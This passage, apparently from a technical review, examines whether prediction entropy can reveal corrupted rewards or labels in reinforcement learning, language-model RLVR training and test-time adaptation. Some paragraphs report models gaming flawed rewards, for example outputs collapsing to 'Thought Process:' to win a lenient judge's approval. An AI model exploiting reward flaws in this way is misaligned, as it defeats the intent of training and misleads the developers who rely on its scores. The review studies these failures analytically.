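Inverted rewards are a case of consistent corruption, but the inversion came at the start of training, when a policy changes quickly whatever the rewards are. Trust also rose gradually in the run with Gaussian noise, so some of the recovery after the inversion could be ordinary training progress. The paper shows no trust curve for a clean control run.

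The linear decline in the learning rate adds to the problem. If the rate fell towards zero, it had dropped to about 30% of its starting value after 70% of training, and the smaller steps alone would reduce policy drift and raise trust. Trust might therefore have recovered late in the first experiment even if the false rewards had continued.

Zhang and colleagues also present a simpler demonstration without reinforcement learning. A learner estimates a hidden value from unreliable observations, and its estimate keeps oscillating without the trust mechanism but converges with it. However, any smaller update would reduce the oscillation. If the noise is independent and the estimate moves halfway towards each new observation, its variance is a third of a single observation's, compared with about 5% if it moves a tenth of the way. A fair comparison would therefore include a learner with a fixed,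 smaller step.

The paper reports only average trust. The most direct test would be to check whether trust was lower for the experiences whose rewards the researchers had replaced. They know which ones these are, so they could calculate one AUROC for trust and another for entropy variance alone.

### A direct test with the entropy of predicted returns

*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the entropy of corrupted and clean experiences in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experiences. Its method, TRACER, predicts a distribution of possible returns for each experience, calculates the distribution's entropy, H, and multiplies part of the loss by 1/exp(H). An entropy of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.61, and an entropy of 1.5 gives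 0.22.

To test the signal, they drew 500 batches at regular intervals during training, each with 32 clean and 32 corrupted experiences. The share of batches in which the corrupted experiences had the higher average entropy fluctuated but tended to rise over training. The corrupted experiences also tended to have higher entropy when the method didn't use entropy to weight the loss, so the weighting alone didn't create the difference.

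Averages over 32 experiences are much easier to tell apart than single experiences. Suppose entropy is normally distributed with the same spread for clean and corrupted experiences, but its mean is 0.3 standard deviations higher for the corrupted ones. A random corrupted experience then has higher entropy than a random clean one only 58% of the time, but the average for a corrupted batch is higher than the average for a clean batch 88% of the time. The test shows that corruption raised entropy on average, which isn't enough to identify individual bad experiences reliably.

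TRACER's entropy also differs from policy entropy. It measures uncertainty about returns, and the network that predicts them takes the recorded reward as an input. The signal therefore isn't label-free, and an unusual reward can affect it directly.

In this test, Yang and colleagues corrupted states, actions, rewards and next states together. When they corrupted only the rewards, TRACER had no consistent advantage over RIQL, an earlier robust method that doesn't weight experiences by entropy. The table gives average scores over four seeds with 30% of the rewards corrupted.

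| Task | Random noise: TRACER | Random noise: RIQL | Flipped signs: TRACER | Flipped signs: RIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 40.0 | 43.6 | 41.9 | 44.1 |
| Walker2d | 85.5 | 83.2 | 88.9 | 85.0 |
| Hopper | 85.7 | 84.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 |

TRACER did better in three of the six comparisons and worse in three, including both on HalfCheetah. Its clearest gains came when all four elements were corrupt: it scored 24.5 on average, and RIQL scored 20.3.

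If an attacker flips the sign of a randomly chosen 30% of the rewards, the expected reward is 0.7r − 0.3r = 0.4r, where r is the true reward. In episodes of fixed length, the policy that is best under the true reward is therefore still best. The expected reward has the opposite sign from the true reward only if more than half of the signs are flipped.

### Variance of value-prediction errors

In *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, Zhang and colleagues use a different signal. They call it value prediction error stability, or VPES, although a high value means instability. It is the variance of the errors

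δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V is the agent's forecast of the return from a state, s and s′ are the current and next states, and γ is the discount factor. The method has one trust value for the whole learning process instead of one for each experience. After each round of training, it does the following:

1. Calculate the variance of the recent errors and update its running average.
2. If the new variance is below the running average, raise trust by a small fixed amount.
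3. Otherwise, lower trust by a larger fixed amount.
4. Use trust to scale the learning rate. When trust is below a threshold, the scale can't exceed 1, so an untrusted agent never learns faster than normal.

Suppose the running average is 10, the new variance is 20, and the average moves a tenth of the way towards each new value. The average becomes 11, and since 20 is above 11, trust falls. If trust falls by 0.1 after a bad round and rises by 0.02 after an improvement, the agent needs five rounds of improvement to make up for one bad round. The researchers want trust to fall quickly and recover slowly.

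They tested the method on HalfCheetah with five seeds and 120,000 steps per run. They added a random number between −10 and 10 to the reward with probability 0.5. The full method reduced the share of runs with a late failure from 0.4 to 0.2, a difference of only one run.

In one of the paper's tables, the method does worse than its baseline (88.52 against 127.41) under stationary noise, which has the same distribution throughout training. The trust rule may explain this. Under stationary noise, the variance is above its running average in roughly half of the rounds. With the step sizes in the example, trust then falls by an average of 0.04 per round and drops from 1 to 0 in about 25 rounds, even though the noise isn't getting worse. For trust to hold steady, the variance would have to be below its average in 83% of rounds. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but a persistently low learning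 rate could well lower the score.

The noise in this experiment has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 4.1 per step, so it makes the rewards extremely variable without changing the expected reward. Because the error δ contains the reward, the noise directly raises its variance by about 16.7. VPES should therefore easily detect a change in random reward noise. If the sign of every reward flips, the variance may jump while V is wrong, but it can return to its old level once V fits the new rewards.

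Another version of the paper reports a different experiment, which started from 23 saved agents and randomly flipped the signs of their advantages to make performance collapse. It compared ordinary PPO with a controller that lowers the learning rate by 15% when the return drops sharply. The controller led to a higher final return for 13 of the 23 agents and a more efficient recovery for 12. If the two methods were equally good, the controller would still win at least 13 of 23 comparisons about a third of the time. The controller in this version also reacts to the return itself, an ordinary performance signal that would be wrong if the rewards were false.

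### Other approaches to corrupted rewards

No independent group appears to have published a replication of either method from Zhang and colleagues. Other recent work on corrupted rewards mostly uses the rewards themselves or knowledge of how the corruption works, and makes clearer assumptions about when a method can succeed.

*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) assumes that an adversary can change a portion of the rewards arbitrarily. It estimates the average reward for each state-action pair with a trimmed mean, which limits the influence of extreme values. If the rewards for one pair are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50, their mean is 10.8, but it drops to 1.1 without the highest and lowest values. The method needs many rewards for the same pair, most of them unaltered, so it is better suited to small problems than to a robot with continuous states.

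*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) extends the problem to false observations of the state and updates the agent's estimates only once per batch of experience. It also notes that a corrupted reward is hard to distinguish from a rare but genuine one. Zhang and colleagues try to resolve the same difficulty by using the policy's behaviour instead of repeated observations.

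If a developer knows how often rewards are wrong, correcting the rewards may be enough, without a trust weight. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) builds such a correction into PPO for agents whose rewards come from an imperfect automatic evaluator. It draws on work by Wang and colleagues, who showed that estimated error rates can be used to compute an unbiased estimate of the reward.

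For example, suppose an evaluator gives a reward of 1 to 10% of failed attempts and 0 to 20% of successful ones. The corrected reward is (r′ − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1 − 0.2), which is 1.29 when r′ = 1 and −0.14 when r′ = 0. Its average over the evaluator's errors is exactly 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one. The same approach works for the replaced rewards in HalfCheetah, where (r′ − 0.3m)/0.7 averages to the true reward. In both cases, individual corrected rewards are still noisy.

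*Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (2026) uses the same prediction errors as VPES, but applies a nonlinear function to each one to make learning less sensitive to noise, rather than inferring trust from them. It reports robust learning with noise injected into the rewards. The method would be a useful baseline for VPES because comparing the two could show whether a separate trust variable adds anything to a more robust treatment of the errors.

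*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a method closer to experience trust. Several human experts compare pairs of behaviours, and the system learns a reward function together with a trust value for each expert. This value becomes positive for reliable experts, stays near zero for random ones, and becomes negative for adversarial ones. The system reverses the adversarial experts' answers and so still learns from them.

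This works only if the learned reward is already roughly right. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* points out that if the learned reward were converging on the exact opposite of the true one, the same comparisons would make adversarial experts look reliable and vice versa. An agent that judges rewards by their agreement with its own policy could make the same mistake after training on inverted rewards. For language models with automatically checked answers, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that even a complete training record isn't enough to identify which accepted answers are wrong.

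## Language models trained by reinforcement: falling entropy with good and bad rewards

Researchers have studied policy entropy much more in language models than in simulated robots. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its policy assigns a probability to every possible next token. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the model's final answer with a known solution and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Some researchers have replaced these rewards with coin tosses or with scores computed from the model's own outputs, so we can compare entropy under trustworthy and untrustworthy rewards.

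### Token entropy and why it falls

Token entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each token in the vocabulary at one position in the answer. Developers usually log the average over all positions in a batch of answers. A few positions can dominate this average. If 90 positions have an entropy of 0.01 and ten have an entropy of 1, the average is 0.109, and more than 90% of it comes from the ten. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports higher entropy at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however". *EDIS* (2026) uses the way entropy changes along a single answer, rather than the batch average, to tell correct reasoning from incorrect.

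Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that doesn't need a forecast of the return. The model writes several answers to each problem. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73.

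In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui, Zhang and colleagues derived how such updates change entropy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, write the result as

ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln π(y), A(y)),

the negative covariance between the log-probability of an answer y and its advantage A. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. If the program rewards the common answer, the advantages are 0.5 and −2, the covariance is 0.55, and entropy falls. If it rewards the rare answer, the covariance is −0.55 and entropy rises at first. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, as one would expect if the models already preferred the answers that earned rewards.

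The formula includes the reward but not whether the rewarded answer is correct. A faulty grading program that accepts a model's usual wrong answer therefore lowers entropy, just as a sound one does when it accepts the model's usual correct answer. Rewarding a correct answer that the model rarely gives can raise entropy for a while.

### The proposed law and its revisions

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to training runs that did nothing to hold entropy up:

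R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is performance, H is policy entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, for example, performance is 0.33 at an entropy of 1, 0.44 at 0.5, and 0.50 at zero. It can't go higher, because entropy can't fall below zero. They conclude that a model pays for performance with entropy and stops improving when the entropy runs out.

Entropy falls and performance rises over the same training steps, so a good fit doesn't show that one causes the other. Training with the remedies Cui and colleagues propose also gives results that depart from the curve. These remedies limit updates on tokens with high covariance, either blocking some of those updates (Clip-Cov) or penalising them (KL-Cov). According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a training library's manual page on this work, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary GRPO did once GRPO's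 entropy had levelled off. KL-Cov also raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, and from 45.8 to 52.2 for one with 32 billion.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested the trade-off more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its starting level. Entropy fell sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising and overtook that of a run without the bonus.

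They also found that the relation between entropy and performance depends on the benchmark. The rank correlation was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, 0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark, and only 0.09 on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports a method that drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the final models solved 61.0% of MATH500 at 3 billion parameters and 71.0% at 7 billion. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which entropy stayed high while accuracy repeatedly rose and fell.

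Several ordinary training settings also change entropy. One is clipping, which GRPO and PPO both use to limit each update, usually once a token's probability has changed by 20%. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28%, entropy rose during training instead of collapsing. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also finds that the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it. Jin and colleagues found that more updates per batch amplified the change in entropy in either direction, and that less varied training problems lowered entropy. An observer would have to rule out these causes before attributing a change in entropy to the rewards.

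Low entropy coincided with one fault in these experiments, overconfidence. After training, the model gave higher probabilities to both correct and incorrect answers, and the gap between them narrowed. A bonus that pushed entropy down worsened the problem, and a bonus that kept entropy up reduced it. But all the rewards came from checking answers against known solutions, so this overconfidence can arise without false rewards.

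### Random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and found that its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

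Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model, but decided each reward by a coin toss. They trained it both with and without clipping and logged its entropy. The table compares their results with those of Jin and colleagues, who used true rewards. The two papers used different training problems and tests, so only the directions of the changes are comparable.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Entropy | Accuracy | Source |
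|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | Falls to a low level | Rises quickly, then levels off | Jin and colleagues |
| True rewards with an adaptive entropy bonus | Falls, then returns to about its starting level | Keeps rising | Jin and colleagues |
| Random rewards with clipping | Falls steadily | Sometimes declines | Chen and colleagues |
| Random rewards without clipping | Rises | Often improves | Chen and colleagues |

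The same worthless reward can therefore raise or lower entropy, depending on a setting unrelated to the data. Entropy can also fall under both true and random rewards.

The covariance formula fails here. Random rewards are unrelated to the answers, so the covariance averages zero and entropy should stay constant. Chen and colleagues calculated the next term in the approximation. For a policy that chooses between two options with probabilities β and 1 − β, the average change without clipping has the opposite sign to

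Φ = 1 + (1 − 2β) ln(β/(1 − β)).

At β = 0.6, Φ is 0.92 and entropy falls. At β = 0.95, Φ is −1.65 and entropy rises, because random updates tend to make a very confident policy less confident. Clipping works against this rise because it favours tokens that are already likely. With a limit of 20%, one update can raise a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012.

Chen and colleagues report that outcomes varied widely in other model families. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained earlier on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 steps of unclipped training with random rewards. Around step 150, its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply. With clipping, it improved without this failure. The 32-billion-parameter QwQ model also improved at first when trained on hard competition problems, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-7B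 made no meaningful progress on them.

Researchers still disagree about why random rewards can help. One explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math's training data already included the MATH500 test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the model could reconstruct 54.6% of these problems from the first 60% of each problem's text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines how training with false rewards might activate memorised answers.

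Chen and colleagues argue instead that a model benefits from random rewards if it is already strong on the training problems. If n of G answers are correct, the correct answers lose an expected n(G − n)/G in relative reward when rewards are random. With 16 answers per problem, this loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The calculation better explains why training is steadier for strong models than why they improve, since random rewards give correct answers no advantage on average.

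*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the training data may need to contain very little. Its prompts combined an instruction to solve a maths problem with a string of random tokens, and its rewards were random. Training an OLMo-2 checkpoint this way for 500 steps raised its accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, so the effect isn't limited to one model family.

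The rewards in these cases were untrustworthy by any definition, but the model often got better at the task. An alarm would correctly flag the data, but it would often be a false alarm if the monitor was meant to detect harm to the model.

### Noisy and exploitable rewards

Real reward programs usually make occasional mistakes. Random mistakes multiply the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, so the correction for an imperfect evaluator, described earlier, divides by that factor. If a program accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, the factor is 0.6.

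If the advantage is the reward minus the group average, the covariance shrinks by the same factor, and entropy should fall 60% as fast as it would with perfect rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes this figure. Cutting the learning rate by 40% would also slow the decline, so a slow decline in entropy isn't much evidence of noise.

Reward noise often does limited damage. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

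Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In one controlled test in the survey, a program gave false rewards to answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. In another, a language model acted as the judge and tended to approve answers that began like a chain of reasoning. After training against this judge, 94% of the outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". False rewards of this kind are consistent corruption. A model that always writes the same opening is likely to have low entropy there, but so is a healthy model that has learned a fixed answer format.

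Gupta and Joshi advise researchers not to rely on entropy as a sign of healthy training. They recommend logging a trusted reward alongside the reward the model receives, and testing more than one model family. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a model by reinforcement, 44 use a Qwen model, so there is little evidence for other families.

### The model's own answers as the reward

When correct answers are hard to obtain, developers can compute a reward from the model itself. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses the negative of the average token entropy, which directly rewards the model for being confident. Majority voting rewards confidence less directly. The model answers each problem several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every answer that matches it earns a reward.

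In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues show why both kinds of reward tend to amplify what the model already prefers. Let p be the probability of the majority answer. If the model trained on one fixed vote until it converged, the new probability would be

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β sets how strongly a penalty holds the model near its previous policy. With β = 1, a probability of 0.40 becomes 0.64, then 0.83 and 0.93 after two more rounds. A real training step covers only part of this distance, but in the same direction. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula, so entropy shrinks along the same path whether the majority is right or wrong.

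He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small general model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On three sets of competition problems, training with majority voting at first matched or beat training with true labels. Accuracy then fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. They tuned five rewards of this kind separately, and nearly all the settings eventually failed. Even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

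Entropy fell faster under majority voting than in the control run with true labels, which is the clearest difference between the two kinds of reward in any of these experiments. But entropy was also falling early on, while accuracy was improving, so the faster fall didn't show when the labels began to do harm. A developer without true labels also has no control run to compare with.

In a smaller test, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with confidence as the reward. In 22 cases, the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only made the model more confident in it. In the other three, the answer changed between right and wrong.

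A wrong majority label also becomes more harmful as entropy falls. Suppose two of eight answers agree on a wrong result and the other six are wrong in different ways. The six correctly earn nothing, so 75% of the rewards are correct even though the label is wrong. If seven answers later agree on the wrong result and the eighth is also wrong, only 12.5% of the rewards are correct. Gupta and Joshi report a real example of the early stage, where 37% of the majority labels and 92% of the rewards were correct.

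### True labels, majority labels and masked errors

A study from May 2026 tested whether the wrong labels themselves cause the collapse. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained three Qwen3 base models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Microsoft's Phi4-mini-instruct. The training set had 17,398 mathematics problems. The models went through it twice, in batches of 64 problems with eight answers each, which comes to about 540 steps. The researchers compared three kinds of label:

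- the true answer to every problem;
- the majority answer;
- the majority answer, with a weight of zero on every problem where it was wrong.

With majority labels, performance improved at first and then fell rapidly. The share of correct labels had been declining continually before the drop, as the model trained on its own mistakes and repeated them in the next vote. Masking the wrong labels stabilised performance. The results were similar for all four models and on a set of logic puzzles.

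The masked run makes this stronger evidence than the digit experiment by Zhang and colleagues, because it keeps the majority vote and removes only the errors. But masking also leaves out the problems that are hardest for the model, which may contribute to the stability. Masking isn't a practical remedy, since the researchers needed the true answers to know which labels to mask.

Wang and colleagues then tested ways to use a limited number of true labels. In each run, 20% of the problems got one. One version chose these problems at random. Another chose the problems with the highest entropy across the model's final answers, and the remaining problems kept their majority labels. The researchers' own method, CARE, trains small classifiers to predict which majority labels are wrong and which corrections would change the training signal most. It also discards problems whose labels look unreliable.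 The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Labels | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 | 15.6 |
| Majority vote only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 26.3 |
| 20% true, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 | 26.2 |
| 20% true, chosen by entropy | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 | 25.5 |
| 20% true, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 | 30.1 |
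| All true | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 | 30.1 |

The majority-voting scores are well above those of the untrained models, although the runs later collapsed. The table probably shows each run's peak, since the study's stated aim is to maximise the performance of the best checkpoint.

Using entropy to choose which problems get a true label beat choosing at random for only one of the four models. Entropy can select the less useful problem. For example, on one problem, seven of eight answers agree on a wrong result and the eighth is correct. On another, four agree on a wrong result, and the other four are all different and also wrong. The entropy of the answers is 0.38 on the first problem and 1.39 on the second, so an entropy rule would select the second for a true label. But that label gives all eight answers a reward of zero, and the model learns nothing from it. The more damaging label is on the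 first problem, where the model is confidently wrong and a true label would reverse every advantage.

### Entropy as a target

Prediction entropy could in principle be evidence about the rewards as long as training doesn't act on it directly. Once a developer rewards low entropy, a low reading mainly shows that training has lowered it, and no longer distinguishes a model that has learned the task from one that has become predictable in another way. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the two entropy-based rewards led to repetitive text, because repeated tokens are easy to predict and lower the average entropy. A reward based on the probability of the whole answer made the answers too short.

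Majority voting has the same weakness even though its formula doesn't include entropy, because answers agree more when entropy is low. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence.

Keeping entropy high also makes it less informative. The adaptive bonus that Jin and colleagues used keeps entropy near a chosen threshold whether the rewards are true or false. The bonus strength this requires might still depend on whether the rewards are true, but they used it only to control entropy.

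Entropy is more useful when an external check determines which answers are correct. KL-Cov gained 6.4 points on the 32-billion-parameter model in runs with verified rewards, and it limits how fast the model becomes confident without using confidence as proof that an answer is correct. *Reasoning with Exploration* similarly adds a limited entropy term to an advantage that comes from verified rewards. CARE uses the spread of the model's answers as one of several inputs, and its classifiers learn how to interpret that spread from true labels. In each case, the information about correctness comes from the external check, so these gains don't show that entropy could replace it.

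### Entropy as an early warning

None of these studies tests entropy as an alarm by measuring how many steps of warning it gives before accuracy falls, or how often it gives false alarms in healthy runs. He and colleagues do record how many steps a model takes to collapse, but they use the number to predict how much the model would gain from reinforcement learning with true rewards.

An alarm for low entropy would have falsely flagged the method in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* that reached near-zero entropy early and kept its accuracy. It would also have missed the random rewards in Chen and colleagues' unclipped runs, where entropy rose. An alarm for rising entropy would have caught those runs, but it would also have falsely flagged the run with true rewards and a higher clipping limit.

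Answer length and formatting can be easier to interpret than entropy. In one failed run from *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Over the same period, its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final result dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. A developer can log both measurements without knowing any correct answers. However, they reveal a breakdown in the output rather than false rewards, and the paper doesn't report that they gave advance warning.

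For false labels, the decline in label accuracy that Wang and colleagues observed before the collapse is a more promising signal, but measuring it requires a small number of true answers. In one majority-vote run that Gupta and Joshi describe, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within some 260 steps while the reward itself kept rising. If a developer checked one randomly chosen reward on each of 100 problems with trusted answers, the standard error at 80% would be four percentage points, so a fall that large would be clear.

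## Entropy as a filter on new data and on a model's answers

Developers also use entropy after training, when a model handles new, unlabeled inputs. In most of these uses, the model first learned from trusted labels, so there is more reason to trust its entropy than in the digit experiment, where the network trained on suspect labels from the start.

### Learning from unlabelled inputs

Test-time adaptation adjusts a deployed model's weights to the inputs it receives, such as photographs from a camera with a dirty lens. *Tent* (2020) does this by minimising the entropy of the model's predictions.

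If there are two classes and a is the difference between their raw scores, the derivative of the entropy with respect to a is −a p(1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). A step that lowers entropy therefore makes the model more confident in whichever answer it already prefers. At a = 2, the derivative is −0.21 whether that answer is right or wrong. The method can still help when most of the answers are right, because it adjusts weights that the images share.

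Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* that the most uncertain inputs can do harm. Their method, EATA, excludes any input whose entropy H is above a threshold E₀ and weights the others by exp(E₀ − H). They set E₀ to 0.4 ln C, where C is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the threshold is 2.76 nats, so an input with an entropy of 1 nat gets a weight of 5.8, one with 2.5 gets 1.3, and one with 3 is excluded.

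ImageNet-C is a set of photographs with artificial noise, blur and weather effects. On the images with the heaviest Gaussian noise, a network without adaptation got 97.8% wrong. Tent reduced the error to 71.6%, and adding the entropy filter reduced it to 65.7% while using only about half of the images for updates.

This supports one part of the case for experience trust, since a learner did better by ignoring the inputs it was least sure about. But the unreliable part was the answer the model supplied for itself, not the inputs, which nobody had falsified. Entropy measures the reliability of that answer more directly than it measures whether someone else's label is true. Niu and colleagues also compared eight thresholds by their error on labelled test images. Error was lowest for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.5 times ln C and higher on either side.

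### Confidence from a misleading cue

*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) tested the filter on data where low entropy is a poor guide to accuracy. In the training images of Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, each type of bird usually appears on a particular background, but the test set also contains birds on the other background. In the group of images that the network classified worst, the quarter with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy. Image-attribution maps suggested that the network had relied mainly on the background when it made confident mistakes.

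The paper explains this with a linear classifier, whose raw score is the sum of contributions from different features. Suppose that in one picture the bird's shape contributes 3 to the score for "waterbird" and the background contributes 0.5, while in another the shape contributes −1 and the background 4.5. Both scores are 3.5 and both entropies are 0.13 nats, even though the shape in the second picture counts against "waterbird". Entropy can't distinguish the two pictures because it depends only on the total score.

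The paper's method, DeYO, keeps the entropy filter and also tests whether the prediction depends on the bird's shape. It cuts the image into patches, shuffles them to destroy the shape, and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. If the probability drops from 0.95 to 0.40, the shape mattered. If it only drops to 0.90, the prediction probably relies on something else, so DeYO doesn't learn from the image.

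| Method | Average accuracy on Waterbirds (%) | Accuracy in the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 83.2 | 64.9 |
| Tent | 83.0 | 54.1 |
| EATA | 82.4 | 52.4 |
| DeYO | 87.4 | 73.9 |

EATA lowered accuracy on the worst group by 12.5 points, while average accuracy fell by less than one point. This is a documented case of the failure that concerns Zhang and colleagues, where a headline score hides damage to a model, but here the entropy filter helped cause the damage. DeYO's remedy also depends on the developer knowing that shape is the right cue. For the chest X-rays in which an enlarged heart was linked to the direction of the view, the developer would need to know to test the view.

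### Long, changing streams

Small errors can build up when a model keeps adapting for a long time. When Niu and colleagues ran Tent on one type of image corruption after another without resetting it, its accuracy fell to 0% after the first three types. EATA remained stable, but it also penalises changes to important weights, so its filter may not be the only reason.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, describe the end state as a model that predicts only a few classes, whatever the input. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) says such failures occur because errors in the model's self-generated labels accumulate in its weights. *CTTA-T* (2025) reports the same kind of collapse in text models on long sequences of tasks.

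A model that has collapsed to answering "dog" with a probability near 1 for every picture has an average entropy close to zero, lower than most healthy models. The collapse is easier to detect from the entropy of the model's average prediction. With ten equally common classes, a healthy model's predictions average to roughly equal probabilities, which gives an entropy near 2.30 nats, while the collapsed model's average still has an entropy near zero. This check needs no labels, but it requires a rough idea of how common the classes are.

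Periodic resets to the original weights limit the damage. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) triggers resets based on entropy instead of a fixed schedule. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the entropy, and resets the model when |H − μ|/σ exceeds a threshold k. If μ is 1.2, σ is 0.2 and the new entropy is 1.75, the score is 2.75, which triggers a reset at k = 2.5 but not at k = 3. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, a sudden fall in entropy can also trigger a reset.

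Mishra tested this on nine streams of a million images each, in which the type of corruption kept changing. Accuracy averaged 16.8% without adaptation, 41.6% with resets at fixed intervals and 44.2% with resets triggered by entropy. Entropy-triggered resets beat fixed intervals by 5.7 points when the corruption changed fastest and by 0.5 points when it changed slowest.

These results don't establish that entropy detected the changes. If the entropies were independent and normally distributed, then even with no change in the images, a threshold of 2.5 would trigger a reset about once in 80 steps, and a threshold of 3 about once in 370. The fixed schedule typically resets every 1,000 steps, so the new method may have done better simply because it reset more often. The paper doesn't report the number of resets or false alarms. A control with equally frequent resets at random times would show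 whether the timing mattered. Reported accuracy also varied with the threshold. It was 43.5% at k = 2, 42.8% at k = 3, and highest in between.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse when it ran Tent, EATA and a simpler method on 256 batches of small photographs that cycled through six corruptions, though this stream is far shorter than Mishra's. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise was 74.4% the first time and 76.4% when the noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (2026) found entropy-based adaptation markedly more fragile when inputs arrive one at a time, because each update is noisy. Niu and colleagues had seen an extreme case, in which both Tent and their entropy filter scored 0.1% with single images. A sliding window of the last 64 images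 raised the filtered version to 32.4%.

### Alarms for changing data

Drift detection warns that a model's data may have changed, without altering the model. *Uncertainty-Based Drift Detection*, a page in the documentation of the DataEval software library, describes a simple version. A classifier processes a reference set and a batch of new inputs, and a statistical test compares the entropies of its predictions on the two sets.

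One such test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Suppose 90 of 100 reference images have an entropy below 0.5 nats but only 65 of 100 new images do, and this gap of 0.25 is the largest. With samples of this size, a gap above about 0.19 arises by chance less than 5% of the time, so the detector raises an alarm. A developer who ran this test every day would average up to 18 false alarms a year even if the distribution never changed.

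For a continuous stream, *Autoregressive based Drift Detection Method* (2022) describes a detector that passes a network's uncertainty to ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and compares the averages of its older and newer parts. In its basic form, for values between 0 and 1, it raises an alarm when the averages differ by more than

√[ln(4n/δ) / (2m)], with m = n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁).

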